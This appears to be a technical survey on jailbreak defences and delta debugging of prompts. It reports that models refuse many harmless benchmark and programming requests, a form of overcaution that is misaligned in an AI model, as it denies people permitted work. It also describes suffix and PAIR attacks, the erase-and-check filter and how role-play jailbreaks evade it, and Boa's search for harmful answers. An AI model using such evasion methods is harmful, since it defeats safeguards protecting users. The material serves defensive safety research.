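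The experiments don't establish such a length either. A successful attack with a five-token suffix proves that five tokens are enough for that request, but a failed attack may only mean that the search missed a suffix that works. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token suffixes, and the attack used for training, which picks candidates greedily with the help of gradients, tries a tiny fraction of them.

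Resistance to suffixes is also weak evidence of resistance to other changes to a prompt. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request, succeeded against Vicuna 7B 84% of the time before training and between 42% and 55% afterwards. The success rate after training did not fall steadily as the training suffixes got longer.

### Erase-and-check

A developer can avoid the search by building a defence that is easy to analyse. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) starts with a safety filter, a program that labels a prompt harmful or safe. An attacker can fool the filter by adding text to a harmful prompt. The paper's procedure, erase-and-check, removes text from the prompt and runs the filter again. For a maximum erase length of d tokens, it works as follows.

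1. Run the filter on the whole prompt. If the filter labels it harmful, reject the prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter on the rest. Keep removing one token at a time until d tokens are gone, and reject the prompt as soon as the filter labels any version harmful.
3. If the filter has labelled every version safe, accept the prompt.

Let P be a harmful prompt and α the text an attacker adds to the end. Both functions below return 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe", and the averages run over a set of harmful prompts. The theorem is

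average of erase-and-check(P + α) ≥ average of filter(P), for every α of at most d tokens.

If α has at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is P itself. So if the filter labels P harmful, erase-and-check rejects P + α, whatever the added tokens are. With d = 20, this takes at most 21 runs of the filter, even though a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ suffixes of 20 tokens.

Erase-and-check works because it creates a limited kind of monotonicity. The filter alone may reject a prompt but accept the same prompt with extra text. With erase-and-check, if the filter rejects a prompt, the defence also rejects that prompt with up to d tokens added at the end. A failing input here is a harmful prompt with added text that gets past the defence. By the theorem, if the filter recognizes the original prompt as harmful, any such failing input needs at least d + 1 added tokens.

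Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Llama 2, instructed to classify prompts, recognized 92% of 520 requests as harmful. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, recognized all 120 requests held out for testing. The theorem turns these rates into guaranteed minimum detection rates against any suffix of up to d tokens, without the need to simulate attacks.

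If an attacker adds text in other places, the procedure has to erase more combinations. The table gives the number of filter runs for a 30-token prompt when the attacker has added at most six tokens.

| Where the attacker adds text | What the procedure erases | Filter runs |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | The last one to six tokens | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | Every block of up to six tokens | 166 |
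| In scattered places | Every set of up to six tokens | 768,212 |

With the DistilBERT filter, protecting against six scattered tokens took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, while protecting against one block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds.

A larger d also makes false alarms more likely, because the filter checks more shortened versions of each prompt and could wrongly flag any of them. Against suffixes of 20 tokens, erase-and-check still accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Llama 2 accepted fewer safe prompts when the procedure checked every block in the prompt.

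Kumar and colleagues offer variants that need less computation but lack the guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened versions, and it caught more than 90% of attacks with up to 20 added tokens. If the filter had flagged only the exact original prompt, this variant would have caught about 30%, so the filter must also have flagged many prompts with a few tokens too many or too few. This result is specific to the attacks and filter tested, and a new attack could change it.

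The theorem covers only the filter, not the language model behind it. If the filter doesn't recognize a harmful request, the theorem gives no guarantee for that request, with or without added text. A rewritten request counts as a new prompt, which the filter may not recognize.

### Requests that erasing doesn't expose

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in the preprint *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested erase-and-check on 100 prompts of this kind, jailbreaks that read as ordinary language, such as role-play scenarios. They ran the prompts on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The harmful intent in these prompts is spread through the whole text, so removing the end doesn't leave a plain harmful request for the filter to detect.

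Pratap and colleagues erased 10%, 30% and 50% of each prompt from the end (about 40, 118 and 198 tokens). The attacks succeeded 13.16% of the time at all three depths, compared with 13.33% with no defence. In all 1,800 records, the shortened versions were either all safe or all unsafe. They call this a gap in the certificate's completeness. The theorem still holds, since it applies only to prompts that consist of a recognized harmful request plus a short addition.

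Erase-and-check rejects a prompt if the filter labels even one version harmful, so it should have caught all 283 records in which every version was unsafe. But Pratap and colleagues count 91 of these, or 32.16%, as jailbreaks that the defence missed. Perhaps "unsafe" here describes the model's answers and not the filter's labels. A success rate of 13.16% means about 237 successful jailbreaks among the 1,800 records, so the other 146 must come from records in which every version was safe. These 146 are the clearer evidence for the gap, because the defence had no unsafe version to detect.

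The results for individual models raise another doubt. Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo 3.1 refused all 100 prompts without a defence, but with erase-and-check the attacks succeeded 4%, 11% and 1% of the time, respectively. A filter that only rejects prompts can't make a model more willing to answer, so these increases probably come from chance differences between runs or from how the audit implemented the defence. The main result still seems plausible, because it follows from what the theorem doesn't cover.

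The mode for scattered tokens wouldn't extend the guarantee to these prompts, which averaged nearly 400 tokens. Erasing every set of up to three tokens from a prompt of that length takes about 10 million filter runs, and covering a role-play scenario, which is much longer than three tokens, would take far more.

### Searching the answers to one prompt

A proof that no shorter prompt causes a failure must also account for the many answers a model can give to each prompt. Most deployed models choose each token of an answer at random from the most likely candidates, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Repeated sampling shows the common answers but can miss a rare harmful one. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called Boa that searches the tree of possible answers to a fixed prompt.

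Boa's question is whether the model can give an answer that a judge labels harmful and whose probability is at least

τ(n) = ε · L(n).

Here n is the length of the answer in tokens, L(n) is the average probability of the first n tokens of the model's typical answers, and ε is a number the tester chooses. The threshold falls with length because a given long answer is much less probable than a short one. Lin and colleagues mostly used ε = 10⁻⁴.

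Boa first samples ten answers in the ordinary way. If none is harmful, it builds answers token by token and drops any partial answer whose probability falls below the threshold for its length. A judge model scores sampled continuations of each partial answer, and Boa next extends the most promising partial answer. The search can end in three ways.

- It finds a harmful answer. The answer itself is the proof, so this result doesn't depend on how much of the tree Boa has searched.
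- It runs out of partial answers to extend. Boa then reports that no harmful answer exists above the threshold.
- It runs out of time, and the question stays open.

The second result is the useful one for a proof, but it doesn't rule out every answer above the threshold, because Boa applies the threshold to every partial answer. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 for one token and 0.005 for two. If an answer's first token has probability 0.04 and its second has probability 0.9, its total probability is 0.036, which is above the two-token threshold. Boa still drops it after the first token, because 0.04 is below 0.05. A finished search rules out only answers that stay above the threshold at every length. Boa also considers at most the 512 most likely tokens at each step, a limit that Lin and colleagues justify by experience with typical settings. Any result depends on the judge that labels the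 answers.

Lin and colleagues ran Boa on 128 harmful requests and eight models, with a limit of ten minutes per request. On Llama 3.1 8B, it found harmful answers to 24.22% of the requests, compared with 11.7% for ordinary sampling that processed as many tokens. It ran out of time on another 69.53%, and finished the search without finding anything on the remaining 8 requests. On the larger Llama 3.1 70B, it ran out of time on 41.41% of the requests and finished without finding anything on 58 requests.

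The larger model was easier to search because it had fewer plausible tokens at each step, 1.77 on average compared with 2.33. Boa also didn't have to search as deep, since the average refusal was about 12 tokens long for the larger model and 23 for the smaller one. These differences compound, so at those averages the search tree has about 950 branches for the larger model and about 280 million for the smaller one.

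The result of a finished search also applies to only one decoding strategy, the rule for choosing the next token. For 30 of the 128 requests, Boa found no harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B under the model's default strategy but found one under every other strategy that Lin and colleagues tried. When the model chose among a fixed number of the most likely tokens, even when some of them were improbable, Boa found harmful answers to more than 90% of the requests.

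Lin and colleagues describe Boa as a tool for finding failures, not a formal verifier. They suggest, though, that an organization could use it to prove that no jailbreak with a probability above 10⁻⁶ exists for a given set of prompts. The proof would require every search to finish, and a lower threshold leaves a larger tree to search.

A shorter prompt may pass a single test and still be able to fail. When Lin and colleagues checked only the most likely answer from the model Qwen 3 8B, 13.28% of the attack prompts written for it succeeded, but Boa found harmful answers to 46.88% of the same prompts. Proving that no shorter prompt can fail would therefore require completing a search of the possible answers to each one. For the 50,000 prompts of one token, at up to ten minutes each, this could take 347 days on one machine, compared with 50 seconds to test each prompt once, and some of the searches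 would probably still run out of time.

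## What does delta debugging guarantee when it shrinks a failing input?

Delta debugging starts from an input that already fails and removes parts of it while preserving the failure. Its standard algorithm, ddmin, guarantees that the result still fails and is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any one remaining fragment stops the failure. The result may not be the smallest failing input, or even subset-minimal (no smaller subset of it fails), unless the test function meets further conditions. Some newer versions run far fewer tests but do not guarantee 1-minimality.

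### How ddmin works

Trying to remove fragments one at a time is slow when an input has 100,000 lines and nearly all are irrelevant, so Zeller and Hildebrandt's algorithm tries to remove large pieces first.

1. Split the input into n parts of about equal size, starting with n = 2.
2. Test each part on its own. If one fails, discard everything else and go back to step 1 with n = 2.
3. If no part fails, test the input with each part removed in turn. If one of these shorter inputs fails, keep it and go back to step 2 with the remaining parts (or with two halves, if only one part remains).
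4. If none of them fails either, double the number of parts, up to one fragment per part, and go back to step 2.
5. If every part is already a single fragment, stop.

The algorithm stops only after step 3 has removed each remaining fragment separately and none of the shorter inputs has failed, so the result is 1-minimal by definition. This guarantee requires only that the test function always give the same label for the same input, which is often not the case with language models. An unresolved test counts as "didn't fail", so a 1-minimal input may contain fragments whose removal makes the test unresolved instead of making the system pass.

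### The number of tests

ddmin is fastest when one fragment causes the failure and every input containing that fragment fails. Each round then discards half the input, and Zeller shows that at most 2·log₂ n tests are enough for n fragments. With eight fragments, that is six tests. If the failure needs fragments 1, 7 and 8 together, and inputs with only some of them give unresolved results, ddmin needs 19.

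In the worst case, ddmin runs n² + 3n tests on an input of n fragments. In the first phase, every test is unresolved, so ddmin doubles the number of parts each round until each part holds one fragment. The last of these rounds takes 2n tests, the one before it n, the one before that n/2, and so on, for about 4n in all. In the second phase, only the last removal in each round succeeds, so the input shrinks by one fragment per round. These rounds take 2(n − 1) + 2(n − 2) + … + 2 = n² − n tests.

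The Mozilla crash was much closer to the best case. ddmin cut the web page from 896 lines to one in 57 tests, where the best-case limit is 19 and the worst case is 805,504. It cut the recording of 95 user actions to three in 82 tests and 21 minutes, although an earlier report by Cleve and Zeller gives 39 tests for the same reduction.

The last few removals can take the most tests. One of the random inputs that crashed the Unix utility FLEX had a million characters, and ddmin cut it to 2,122 in 494 tests. It then needed more than 10,000 tests to remove one more character. A tester who only wants a short input could reasonably stop at 2,122, but would have no proof that every remaining character is needed to cause the crash.

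Unresolved results also increase the number of tests needed. Cleve and Zeller searched 8,721 edits to the GNU debugger for the one that had broken a feature. Most combinations didn't produce a working program, so nearly all the tests were unresolved and ddmin had to run 470. Grouping the edits by file and directory cut this to 289, and grouping them by function cut it to 97.

*HDD* (Misherghi and Su, 2006) applies the same idea to inputs with a tree structure, such as programs, where functions contain statements and statements contain expressions. It runs ddmin on the functions first, then on the statements of the functions that remain, and so on. If only one branch matters at each level, the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the input's size. On a flat list, the method is the same as ddmin. The corresponding guarantee is that no single node of the tree can be removed without losing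 the failure, which *WDD* (2024), a paper on a weighted variant of delta debugging, calls 1-tree-minimality. Tree-based reducers typically reach it by running repeatedly until a run removes nothing.

Zeller also describes a procedure that needs fewer tests. It shrinks the failing input and grows a passing one until the two differ by a single fragment, rather than aiming for a small input. On the line of HTML that crashed Mozilla, this took seven tests and isolated the opening `<`. Misherghi and Su point out that the fragment doesn't cause the failure by itself, so a programmer may still have to read a large failing input to find what else contributes.

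### How ddmin can miss a smaller failing input

A common shortcut is to skip step 2, which tests each part on its own. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) counted the tests that ddmin ran while shrinking 20 C programs that trigger compiler bugs. Of those tests, 490,896 (54%) were of a part on its own, and only nine of these shrank the program.

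The table shows this shorter version on the eight-fragment prompt, which fails when it contains either fragments 3 and 4 or fragments 5, 6 and 7.

| Test | Input | Result | What ddmin does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {5,6,7,8} | Fails | Discards fragments 1 to 4 |
| 2 | {7,8} | Passes | |
| 3 | {5,6} | Passes | Splits the input into single fragments |
| 4 | {6,7,8} | Passes | |
| 5 | {5,7,8} | Passes | |
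| 6 | {5,6,8} | Passes | |
| 7 | {5,6,7} | Fails | Discards fragment 8 |
| 8 | {6,7} | Passes | |
| 9 | {5,7} | Passes | |
| 10 | {5,6} | Passes (same as test 3) | Stops |

Delta debugging discards {3,4}, the smallest failing input, after the first test and never restores it. The result, {5,6,7}, is 1-minimal, and also subset-minimal because the test function is monotone. But it isn't a minimum, and the ten tests don't rule out that fragment 1 fails on its own.

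The full version of ddmin does better here, but only because of the order of the fragments. It tests {1,2,3,4} first, which fails, and reaches {3,4} after five tests. If the two halves of the prompt were swapped, ddmin would test {5,6,7,8} first and end at {5,6,7} after 13 tests, even if it recorded past results to avoid repeating tests.

The gap between the result and the minimum can be much larger. Suppose a system fails when a 100-fragment prompt contains fragment 100, or all of fragments 1 to 50. This test function is monotone too. ddmin tests the first half and keeps it because it fails. No smaller part of that half fails, so ddmin returns 50 fragments, even though fragment 100 alone would cause the failure. In the Mozilla case, the page contained several `<SELECT>` tags and ddmin similarly returned one of them, but that choice did not make the result larger.

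A tester can look for other causes by removing one fragment of the result from the original prompt and running ddmin again. If the tester removes fragment 6 from the eight-fragment prompt, the second run ends at {3,4}.

Under a monotone test function, the same trick can prove that a result is the minimum. Suppose ddmin cuts a 100-word prompt to six words. The tester removes each of the six from the full prompt in turn, which takes six tests. If all six prompts pass, every failing input must contain all six words, because any input missing one of them is a subset of a prompt that passed and would also pass. The six words are then the minimum. Proving this without monotonicity would take 79 million tests.

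To rule out another cause when several are known, the tester has to remove one fragment from each known cause at the same time, in every combination. For {3,4} and {5,6,7}, that takes 2 × 3 = 6 tests, all of which pass, so no third cause exists. Ten separate causes of three fragments each would take 59,049 tests.

### Smaller failures inside a 1-minimal input

Without monotonicity, a 1-minimal input may contain a smaller failing one, as "do not forget to delete the backups" does. Suppose {5,6,7} and {5} both fail, but {5,6}, {5,7} and {6,7} all pass. Then {5,6,7} is 1-minimal, because removing any one fragment leaves a pair that passes, even though fragment 5 fails on its own. The version of ddmin without step 2 would stop at {5,6,7}.

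The full version would find {5}, because it also tests single fragments on their own before it stops. ddmin therefore guarantees slightly more than 1-minimality. When its result has more than one fragment, none of them fails alone, so a result of three fragments is always subset-minimal. A result of four may not be. Suppose a system fails on the full prompt {1,2,3,4} and on {1,3}, but on nothing else. ddmin tests two halves, four single fragments and four sets of three. All ten pass, so it returns the full prompt.

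Stronger guarantees require more tests. Proving that a 30-fragment result is 2-minimal, meaning that removing any one or two fragments stops the failure, takes 30 + 435 = 465 tests. Checking only single removals takes 30. Zhang and colleagues describe a compromise used by two program reducers, C-Reduce and Vulcan, which try every combination of deletions within a small window that slides along the program. This can find neighbouring fragments that must be deleted together, but not a pair at opposite ends of the program.

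### When the result is the smallest

Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, names three properties that make the search for causes easier:

- *Monotony*: the test function is monotone, though larger inputs may be unresolved.
- *Unambiguity*: if two inputs fail, the part they have in common doesn't pass. Two separate causes are therefore impossible.
- *Consistency*: no test is unresolved.

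Monotony, unambiguity and consistency together guarantee that ddmin returns the minimum. If two inputs fail, their common part doesn't pass (by unambiguity) and isn't unresolved (by consistency), so it fails too. Applying this repeatedly shows that the part common to all failing inputs, M, also fails. Every failing input contains M, so M is the only minimum. Under monotony, ddmin's result is subset-minimal. That result contains M, which fails, so it must be M.

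Unambiguity and consistency are enough to make the minimum unique, but ddmin may not reach it without monotony. For example, the backup instruction fails both in full and when cut to "delete the backups". The common part of these two inputs is the shorter one, which fails, so they satisfy unambiguity. Yet the full instruction is 1-minimal, so ddmin may stop there. The eight-fragment prompt is monotone and consistent but ambiguous, because {3,4} and {5,6,7} both fail, they have no fragments in common, and the empty prompt passes.

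When all three properties hold, n tests are enough to find the minimum M without ddmin, because a fragment belongs to M exactly when the full input passes without it. ddmin is still useful because it can take far fewer than n tests.

Tao and Xue (2025), in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, call these three properties core assumptions of delta debugging. The claim that delta debugging finds the smallest input does depend on them, but the proof that ddmin's result is 1-minimal uses none of them.

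An earlier algorithm, dd, introduced in the 1999 paper, did depend on these three properties. It splits the input in half and, if both halves pass, searches each half while keeping the other in place. With all three properties, it finds the minimum in at most about two tests per fragment. When there is more than one cause, dd can return a set that passes, although Zeller wrote that it still returns a failing set, perhaps not a minimal one. Suppose a system fails when its input contains {1,4} or {2,3}. Both halves, {1,2} and {3,4}, pass. When dd searches the first half with 3 and 4 in place, {1,3,4} fails, so it picks fragment 1. When it searches the second half with 1 and 2 in place, {1,2,3} fails, so it picks fragment 3. It returns {1,3}, which passes.

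ddmin can't make this mistake because it only returns inputs that it has seen fail. Cleve and Zeller later recommended ddmin in place of dd+, an extended version of dd that handles unresolved tests but doesn't guarantee 1-minimality.

### Why the general problem is hard

Without such properties, no efficient method is known that always finds the smallest failing input. Misherghi and Su call the task infeasible in general, and Zhang and colleagues and Tao and Xue describe it as NP-complete. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is the yes-or-no question of whether any failing input has at most k fragments. One test is enough to check a proposed input, but a fast method that always answered the question would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, which researchers have sought for decades without success.

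Finding the smallest failing input is hard even if the test function is monotone and the tester knows exactly how it works. Suppose a system fails once a prompt has mentioned all of 40 topics, and each of the prompt's 100 sentences mentions a few. Adding sentences can't undo the failure, so the test function is monotone. Finding the fewest sentences that mention every topic is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. ddmin quickly finds a selection where removing any sentence would stop the failure, but a different selection with fewer sentences may also cause it.

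A tester who can only run tests faces a second difficulty, which doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about NP-complete problems. Zeller imagines a set of changes for which only three combinations give a definite result: none of the changes, all of them, and one other. Every other test is unresolved and doesn't help locate the third combination, so the tester has to try combinations one by one, which could take about a billion tests with 30 changes.

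Both results concern the worst case, and a particular prompt may be as easy as the eight-fragment one.

### Probabilistic delta debugging

Each time ddmin removes something, it retries the earlier removals that failed, in case one of those parts can now be removed. In Zhang and colleagues' count for the C programs, these retries made up 19% of all tests, and 222 of the 170,884 succeeded.

ProbDD, a probabilistic version by Wang and colleagues, avoids both these repeats and the tests of parts on their own. It gives each fragment a probability p of being necessary for the failure, with the same starting value for all. At each step it deletes the s least necessary-looking fragments, where s maximizes the expected number of fragments removed:

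s · (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₛ).

ProbDD deletes a group of fragments and tests the rest of the input. If the rest still fails, ProbDD leaves those fragments out permanently. If not, it raises each deleted fragment's estimated probability of being needed for the failure, dividing it by 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₛ), where p₁ to pₛ are the current probabilities of the s fragments in the group. A fragment's probability reaches 1 when deleting it alone stops the failure. With eight fragments and a starting probability of 0.25, ProbDD deletes four at a time, then two, then one.

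On 76 reduction tasks, ProbDD took 27% less time than ddmin and ran 52% fewer tests, and the results did not differ significantly in size. Zhang and colleagues also found that ProbDD's probabilities depend almost entirely on the number of rounds, rising by a factor of about 1.58 per round whatever the input. A simpler version that fixes the group sizes in advance and uses no probabilities performed about as well.

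On the eight-fragment prompt, with groups of four, two and one, this simpler version runs the first seven tests in the table above and then stops at {5,6,7}. It skips the last three tests because it already tried deleting fragments 5, 6 and 7 while fragment 8 was still there. This is safe if the test function is monotone. For example, {6,7,8} passed, so its subset {6,7} must pass too. The same reasoning applies to every fragment that ProbDD keeps, so its result is always 1-minimal when the test function is monotone.

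If the reducer never retries a deletion it rejected earlier, the result may not be 1-minimal. Suppose {5,7} fails although {5,7,8} passes. The ten-test run finds {5,7} at test 9, but the simpler version has already stopped by then. In code, this can happen when a program declares a variable and uses it later. Deleting the declaration first breaks the program, so the reducer keeps it. The reducer then deletes the only line that used the variable but never retries the declaration, so the unneeded declaration stays in the result.

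In the experiments, only 76 of ProbDD's 6,871 runs on the C programs (1.1%) ended with a result that wasn't 1-minimal. Those results had an average of 1.49 more fragments that could be removed one at a time. Most tools that use ProbDD run it repeatedly until a run removes nothing. That last run has tried removing each fragment individually from the final input, so the result is 1-minimal for the list of fragments it worked on.

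### Skipping tests that will probably pass

Cleve and Zeller had already suggested that, if the test function is monotone, ddmin can skip every subset of an input that has passed. With no unresolved tests, the worst-case number of tests then grows in proportion to n instead of n². In the ten-test run, this skips tests 8, 9 and 10. But if the test function isn't monotone, ddmin may skip inputs that would have failed.

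Tao and Xue's method skips only some of these tests. It keeps a score m, which starts at 0. Each time a test fails, the score goes up by 1, unless a larger input containing the tested one has already passed. In that case the test has contradicted monotonicity, and the score goes down by 1. When ddmin proposes an input that is part of one that has passed, the method skips it with probability

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ).

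This chance is 50% at the start, 88% at m = 2 and 98% at m = 4. In the ten-test run, m is 2 by test 8. If {5,7} failed although {5,7,8} passed, the method would have an 88% chance of skipping test 9 and missing the failure.

The score is weak evidence of monotonicity. Most failing tests raise it even though they couldn't have contradicted monotonicity, because their inputs aren't part of any passing input. The method also tends to skip the only tests that could lower the score. After four successful reductions with no recorded contradiction, the skipping rate reaches 98%, even if the test function is far from monotone.

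Tao and Xue compared their method with Chisel, a program reducer based on ddmin, on 30 C programs. Their method ran 80.5% fewer tests on average, and it took 59.2% less time on the 24 programs that finished within the three-hour limit. Part of the saving probably comes from skipping inputs that had already been tested. In their small worked example, the method skips 16 of 28 tests, and 11 of those 16 repeat inputs that ddmin had already tested. Recording past results would have avoided those 11 tests without any risk.

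On average, the method took 22% less time than ProbDD despite running 13% more tests, because it spent less time per test. That advantage would probably shrink or disappear with a language model, where most of the time goes into calling the model and the number of calls matters most.

Tao and Xue don't claim 1-minimality, and the method sometimes missed reductions. Its results were larger than Chisel's on three of the 30 programs. On one of them, a program that triggers a bug in the Clang compiler, it skipped four tests that would have failed. For the first, the larger input used an undefined label and didn't compile, so its test should have counted as unresolved instead of passing. For the other three, the larger input ran correctly, but removing an "if" statement let the compiler optimize more aggressively, which exposed the bug. Because it skipped one of these tests, the method failed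 to remove 174 tokens, and its final program was 1.3% larger than Chisel's.

After either of these faster methods, a tester can establish 1-minimality by removing each remaining fragment in turn and retesting. If a shorter input still fails, the tester keeps it and restarts the check. For a prompt reduced to 12 words, the final check takes 12 tests, and it is valid whether or not the test function is monotone.

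## What has delta debugging found in prompts for language models?

Delta debugging has shown that a few words or paragraphs of a prompt are often enough to reproduce a language model's failure, and that models can often do the same task with a much shorter prompt. Most of this work dates from 2026 and uses ddmin, whose result is 1-minimal if the test function always gives the same label for the same input.

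### An early study of code models

In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020), Suneja, Zheng and colleagues applied ddmin to neural networks that label programs as vulnerable or safe. The networks scored well on standard tests, but they might have learned accidental features of the dataset rather than how to recognize bugs. For each vulnerable program that a network labelled correctly, ddmin deleted pieces of code as long as the rest still compiled and the network still labelled it vulnerable. A bug-finding program then checked whether the original bug was still there.

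Neural networks that detect vulnerable code often still reported a vulnerability after ddmin had removed the bug. On one artificial dataset, the best network recognized 99.7% of the vulnerable programs, but only 62.7% still contained the bug after ddmin had shortened them. On code from real projects, the same type of network recognized 69.8%, and 60.8% still contained the bug after shortening. In one example, ddmin removed the assignment that caused the vulnerability, and the network still reported one.

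A single bug-free program that the network calls vulnerable shows that the network is reacting to something other than a bug, whatever the program's length. Minimality matters only when the shortened program keeps its bug, because a different series of deletions might have removed the bug without changing the network's answer. Suneja and colleagues therefore treat 62.7% as an upper bound on how often the network relies on the real bug.

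### Words that trigger a refusal

Zhou and colleagues built DDOR to find the words that make a model refuse a harmless request. It applies ddmin to sentences and then, once only one sentence is left, to words. It skips ddmin's tests of individual parts. If a refusal needs two sentences, DDOR returns both in full, even if most of their words are irrelevant.

DDOR starts by cutting words from the request "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" because it is only one sentence. Suppose the model refuses every version that contains "kill". DDOR cuts the second half, which leaves "How do I kill a", and then cuts "How do", which leaves "I kill a". Two more cuts leave "kill" after about six tests.

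Many triggers are less tidy. Those DDOR found for GPT-5 include "avoid detection?", "a hacking attempt on" and "some questionable methods taxes?". DDOR kept "on" in the second example because, in its test, GPT-5 didn't refuse "a hacking attempt". This may reflect how GPT-5 handles incomplete text more than any sensitivity to the word "on".

Zhou and colleagues grouped 994 triggers for GPT-5 into 15 topics and concluded that all of them concern safety. The largest were illicit activity (28%) and cybersecurity (24%). The starting prompts came from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests designed to look harmful, so sensitive words were bound to be common.

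Three experts checked 400 labels that DDOR's judge, the safety classifier Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, had given to answers in the reduction runs. They agreed with all 200 normal labels and 194 of the 200 refusal labels. DDOR always reports the last shortened prompt that the judge labelled as refused. If the judge's refusal labels are wrong equally often at that last step, about 3% of the reported triggers don't cause a refusal.

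DDOR made an average of 10.57 model calls to find a trigger in prompts from XSTest, a benchmark with about 8 words per prompt, and 17.66 calls for OR-Bench prompts, which average about 18 words. The calls used 6 times as many tokens as the original prompts for XSTest and 9 times as many for OR-Bench. Zhou and colleagues describe this as few calls compared with ORFuzz, an earlier program that generates refused prompts by mutation and makes 600 generation requests by default. But those 600 requests cover a whole run, while DDOR's figures are for one prompt. At DDOR's average of 18.39 calls for GPT-5, finding 994 triggers takes about 18,300 calls.

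### Do the triggers work in other prompts?

DDOR generates new tests by pairing triggers on the same topic. Because refusing a harmful request isn't a failure, two models then rate how harmful each new request is from 1 to 5. DDOR keeps requests with an average rating between 1.5 and 3.5 and discards any that either model rates 5. On 300 prompts labelled by experts, this filter let through 0.51% of the harmful ones, compared with 28.28% for OR-Bench's filter.

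The table shows how often each model refused the original OR-Bench prompts, prompts that a model rewrote in full, prompts built from DDOR's triggers, and prompts from ORFuzz. The rewritten prompts went through the same filter as the DDOR prompts.

| Model | OR-Bench | Full rewrite | DDOR | ORFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 70.3% | 76.6% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 17.3% | 37.9% | 7.3% |
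| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.4% | 12.1% | 38.4% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5 | 66.2% | 61.6% | 73.1% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 52.4% | 43.3% | 56.7% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 44.1% | 48.2% | 56.4% | 17.6% |

DDOR's prompts had the highest refusal rate for every model, averaging 8 percentage points above OR-Bench's. Zhou and colleagues report this as a 19.30% improvement, the average of the six relative increases. A fourth method, RASS, needs access to a model's internals. Its prompts were refused at most 2.17% of the time on the three models where Zhou and colleagues could run it.

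Qwen3-30B refused 29.55% of the new prompts built around one trigger, 37.91% of those with two and 31.12% of those with three, although it had refused every one of these triggers when each was sent alone. Placing triggers in longer, harmless requests therefore usually made a failing input pass, which is strong evidence that refusal isn't monotone. Part of the effect may come from rearranged words, because the model that wrote the prompts could separate or reorder a trigger's words.

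A trigger is therefore sufficient only in the exact form that DDOR tested. Even then, it may cause a refusal for a different reason than the original prompt did. *SEDCoT* (2026), a paper on translating COBOL programs with a language model, gives a toy example. Delta debugging shrinks the crashing input "abc" to "ab", which also crashes the program, but possibly for a different reason. SEDCoT avoids this problem by giving the model the full failing inputs in the early rounds of repair and the shortened ones only in the last round.

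Replacing the trigger with milder words is a better test of whether it caused the original refusal, because the rest of the prompt stays the same. These repairs ended an average of 86.41% of refusals on XSTest and 51.96% on OR-Bench. Some of the OR-Bench prompts that were still refused probably contain a second trigger, which is more likely in longer prompts. In others, the replacement may have been as sensitive as the original words.

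Rewriting the whole prompt ended 63.88% of refusals on OR-Bench, about 12 points more than DDOR's repairs, but changed the meaning more. On XSTest, DDOR's repairs did better by 3.63 points. Zhou and colleagues also tried DDOR on Aider, a programming assistant, running GPT-5 mini. Aider refused 191 of 482 harmless software requests, and DDOR repaired 121 of those 191.

### Cutting the prompt by the model's own citations

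Prompts in commercial systems can be far longer than a benchmark question. In *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems*, Zhu, Mansur and colleagues (2026) report on a document-checking service at Amazon Web Services whose input contained 502 marked paragraphs. Testing an input this long is slow, so they use the model's own citations to narrow the search.

The method works as follows.

1. Wrap each sentence or paragraph of the input in a unique marker, a short code computed from its text.
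2. Instruct the model to quote the passages it relies on, with their markers, before it answers.
3. Discard every passage that the model didn't cite.
4. Split the cited passages into groups and test the groups, as in ddmin, until every remaining passage is needed for the wrong answer.

In step 4, Zhu and colleagues repeat each test and count it as a failure only if the model gives the wrong answer more than a set number of times.

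In one example, a model answers a question about Amazon's cloud documentation. It wrongly says that a function and its container image must belong to the same account, and cites five passages. The method isolates one outdated sentence as the cause in four tests. Without that sentence, the model answers correctly.

The document-checking service compares signed contracts with the data staff entered from them. It kept reporting matching account numbers as different. The model cited 21 of the input's 502 paragraphs, and 28 runs reduced these to three: an instruction, a piece of the contract and the matching data. The instruction required account numbers to match strictly, so the model treated a number with hyphens as different from the same number without them. The error disappeared when the developers changed the instruction. A coding agent given the three paragraphs, the full input and the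 wrong output also found a fix, which changed 36 of the 29,516 input tokens.

A total of 28 runs seems too low if each test was repeated ten times. Checking that each of the three paragraphs is needed takes three tests, which would already be 30 runs. Either the tests had fewer repeats, or 28 is the number of tests, not calls to the model.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on made-up family trees. They gave the model 42 statements, some of them false, and asked questions whose answers depended indirectly on the false ones. The model cited 13 statements when it answered wrongly, and delta debugging cut these to a 1-minimal set of seven that included the false ones.

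### Labels by majority vote

Someone has to know the right answer before a test function can label a wrong one. When nobody does, Zhu and colleagues run the same input at least ten times, treat the most common answer as correct and label the others as failures. They then score each passage s:

score(s) = share of failing runs that cite s − share of passing runs that cite s.

A passage that only failing runs cite scores 1, and one that only passing runs cite scores −1. Developers can use this ranking to decide where to look first, but it doesn't produce a minimal failing input.

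The document-checking service sometimes extracted the wrong spending commitments from a contract, giving three different answers in ten runs. The high-scoring passages included one from the main contract and an instruction to look in the main contract or its amendments. The instruction didn't specify which source to prefer when they disagreed. After a coding agent added 37 tokens to give the amendments priority, all ten runs gave the same correct answer.

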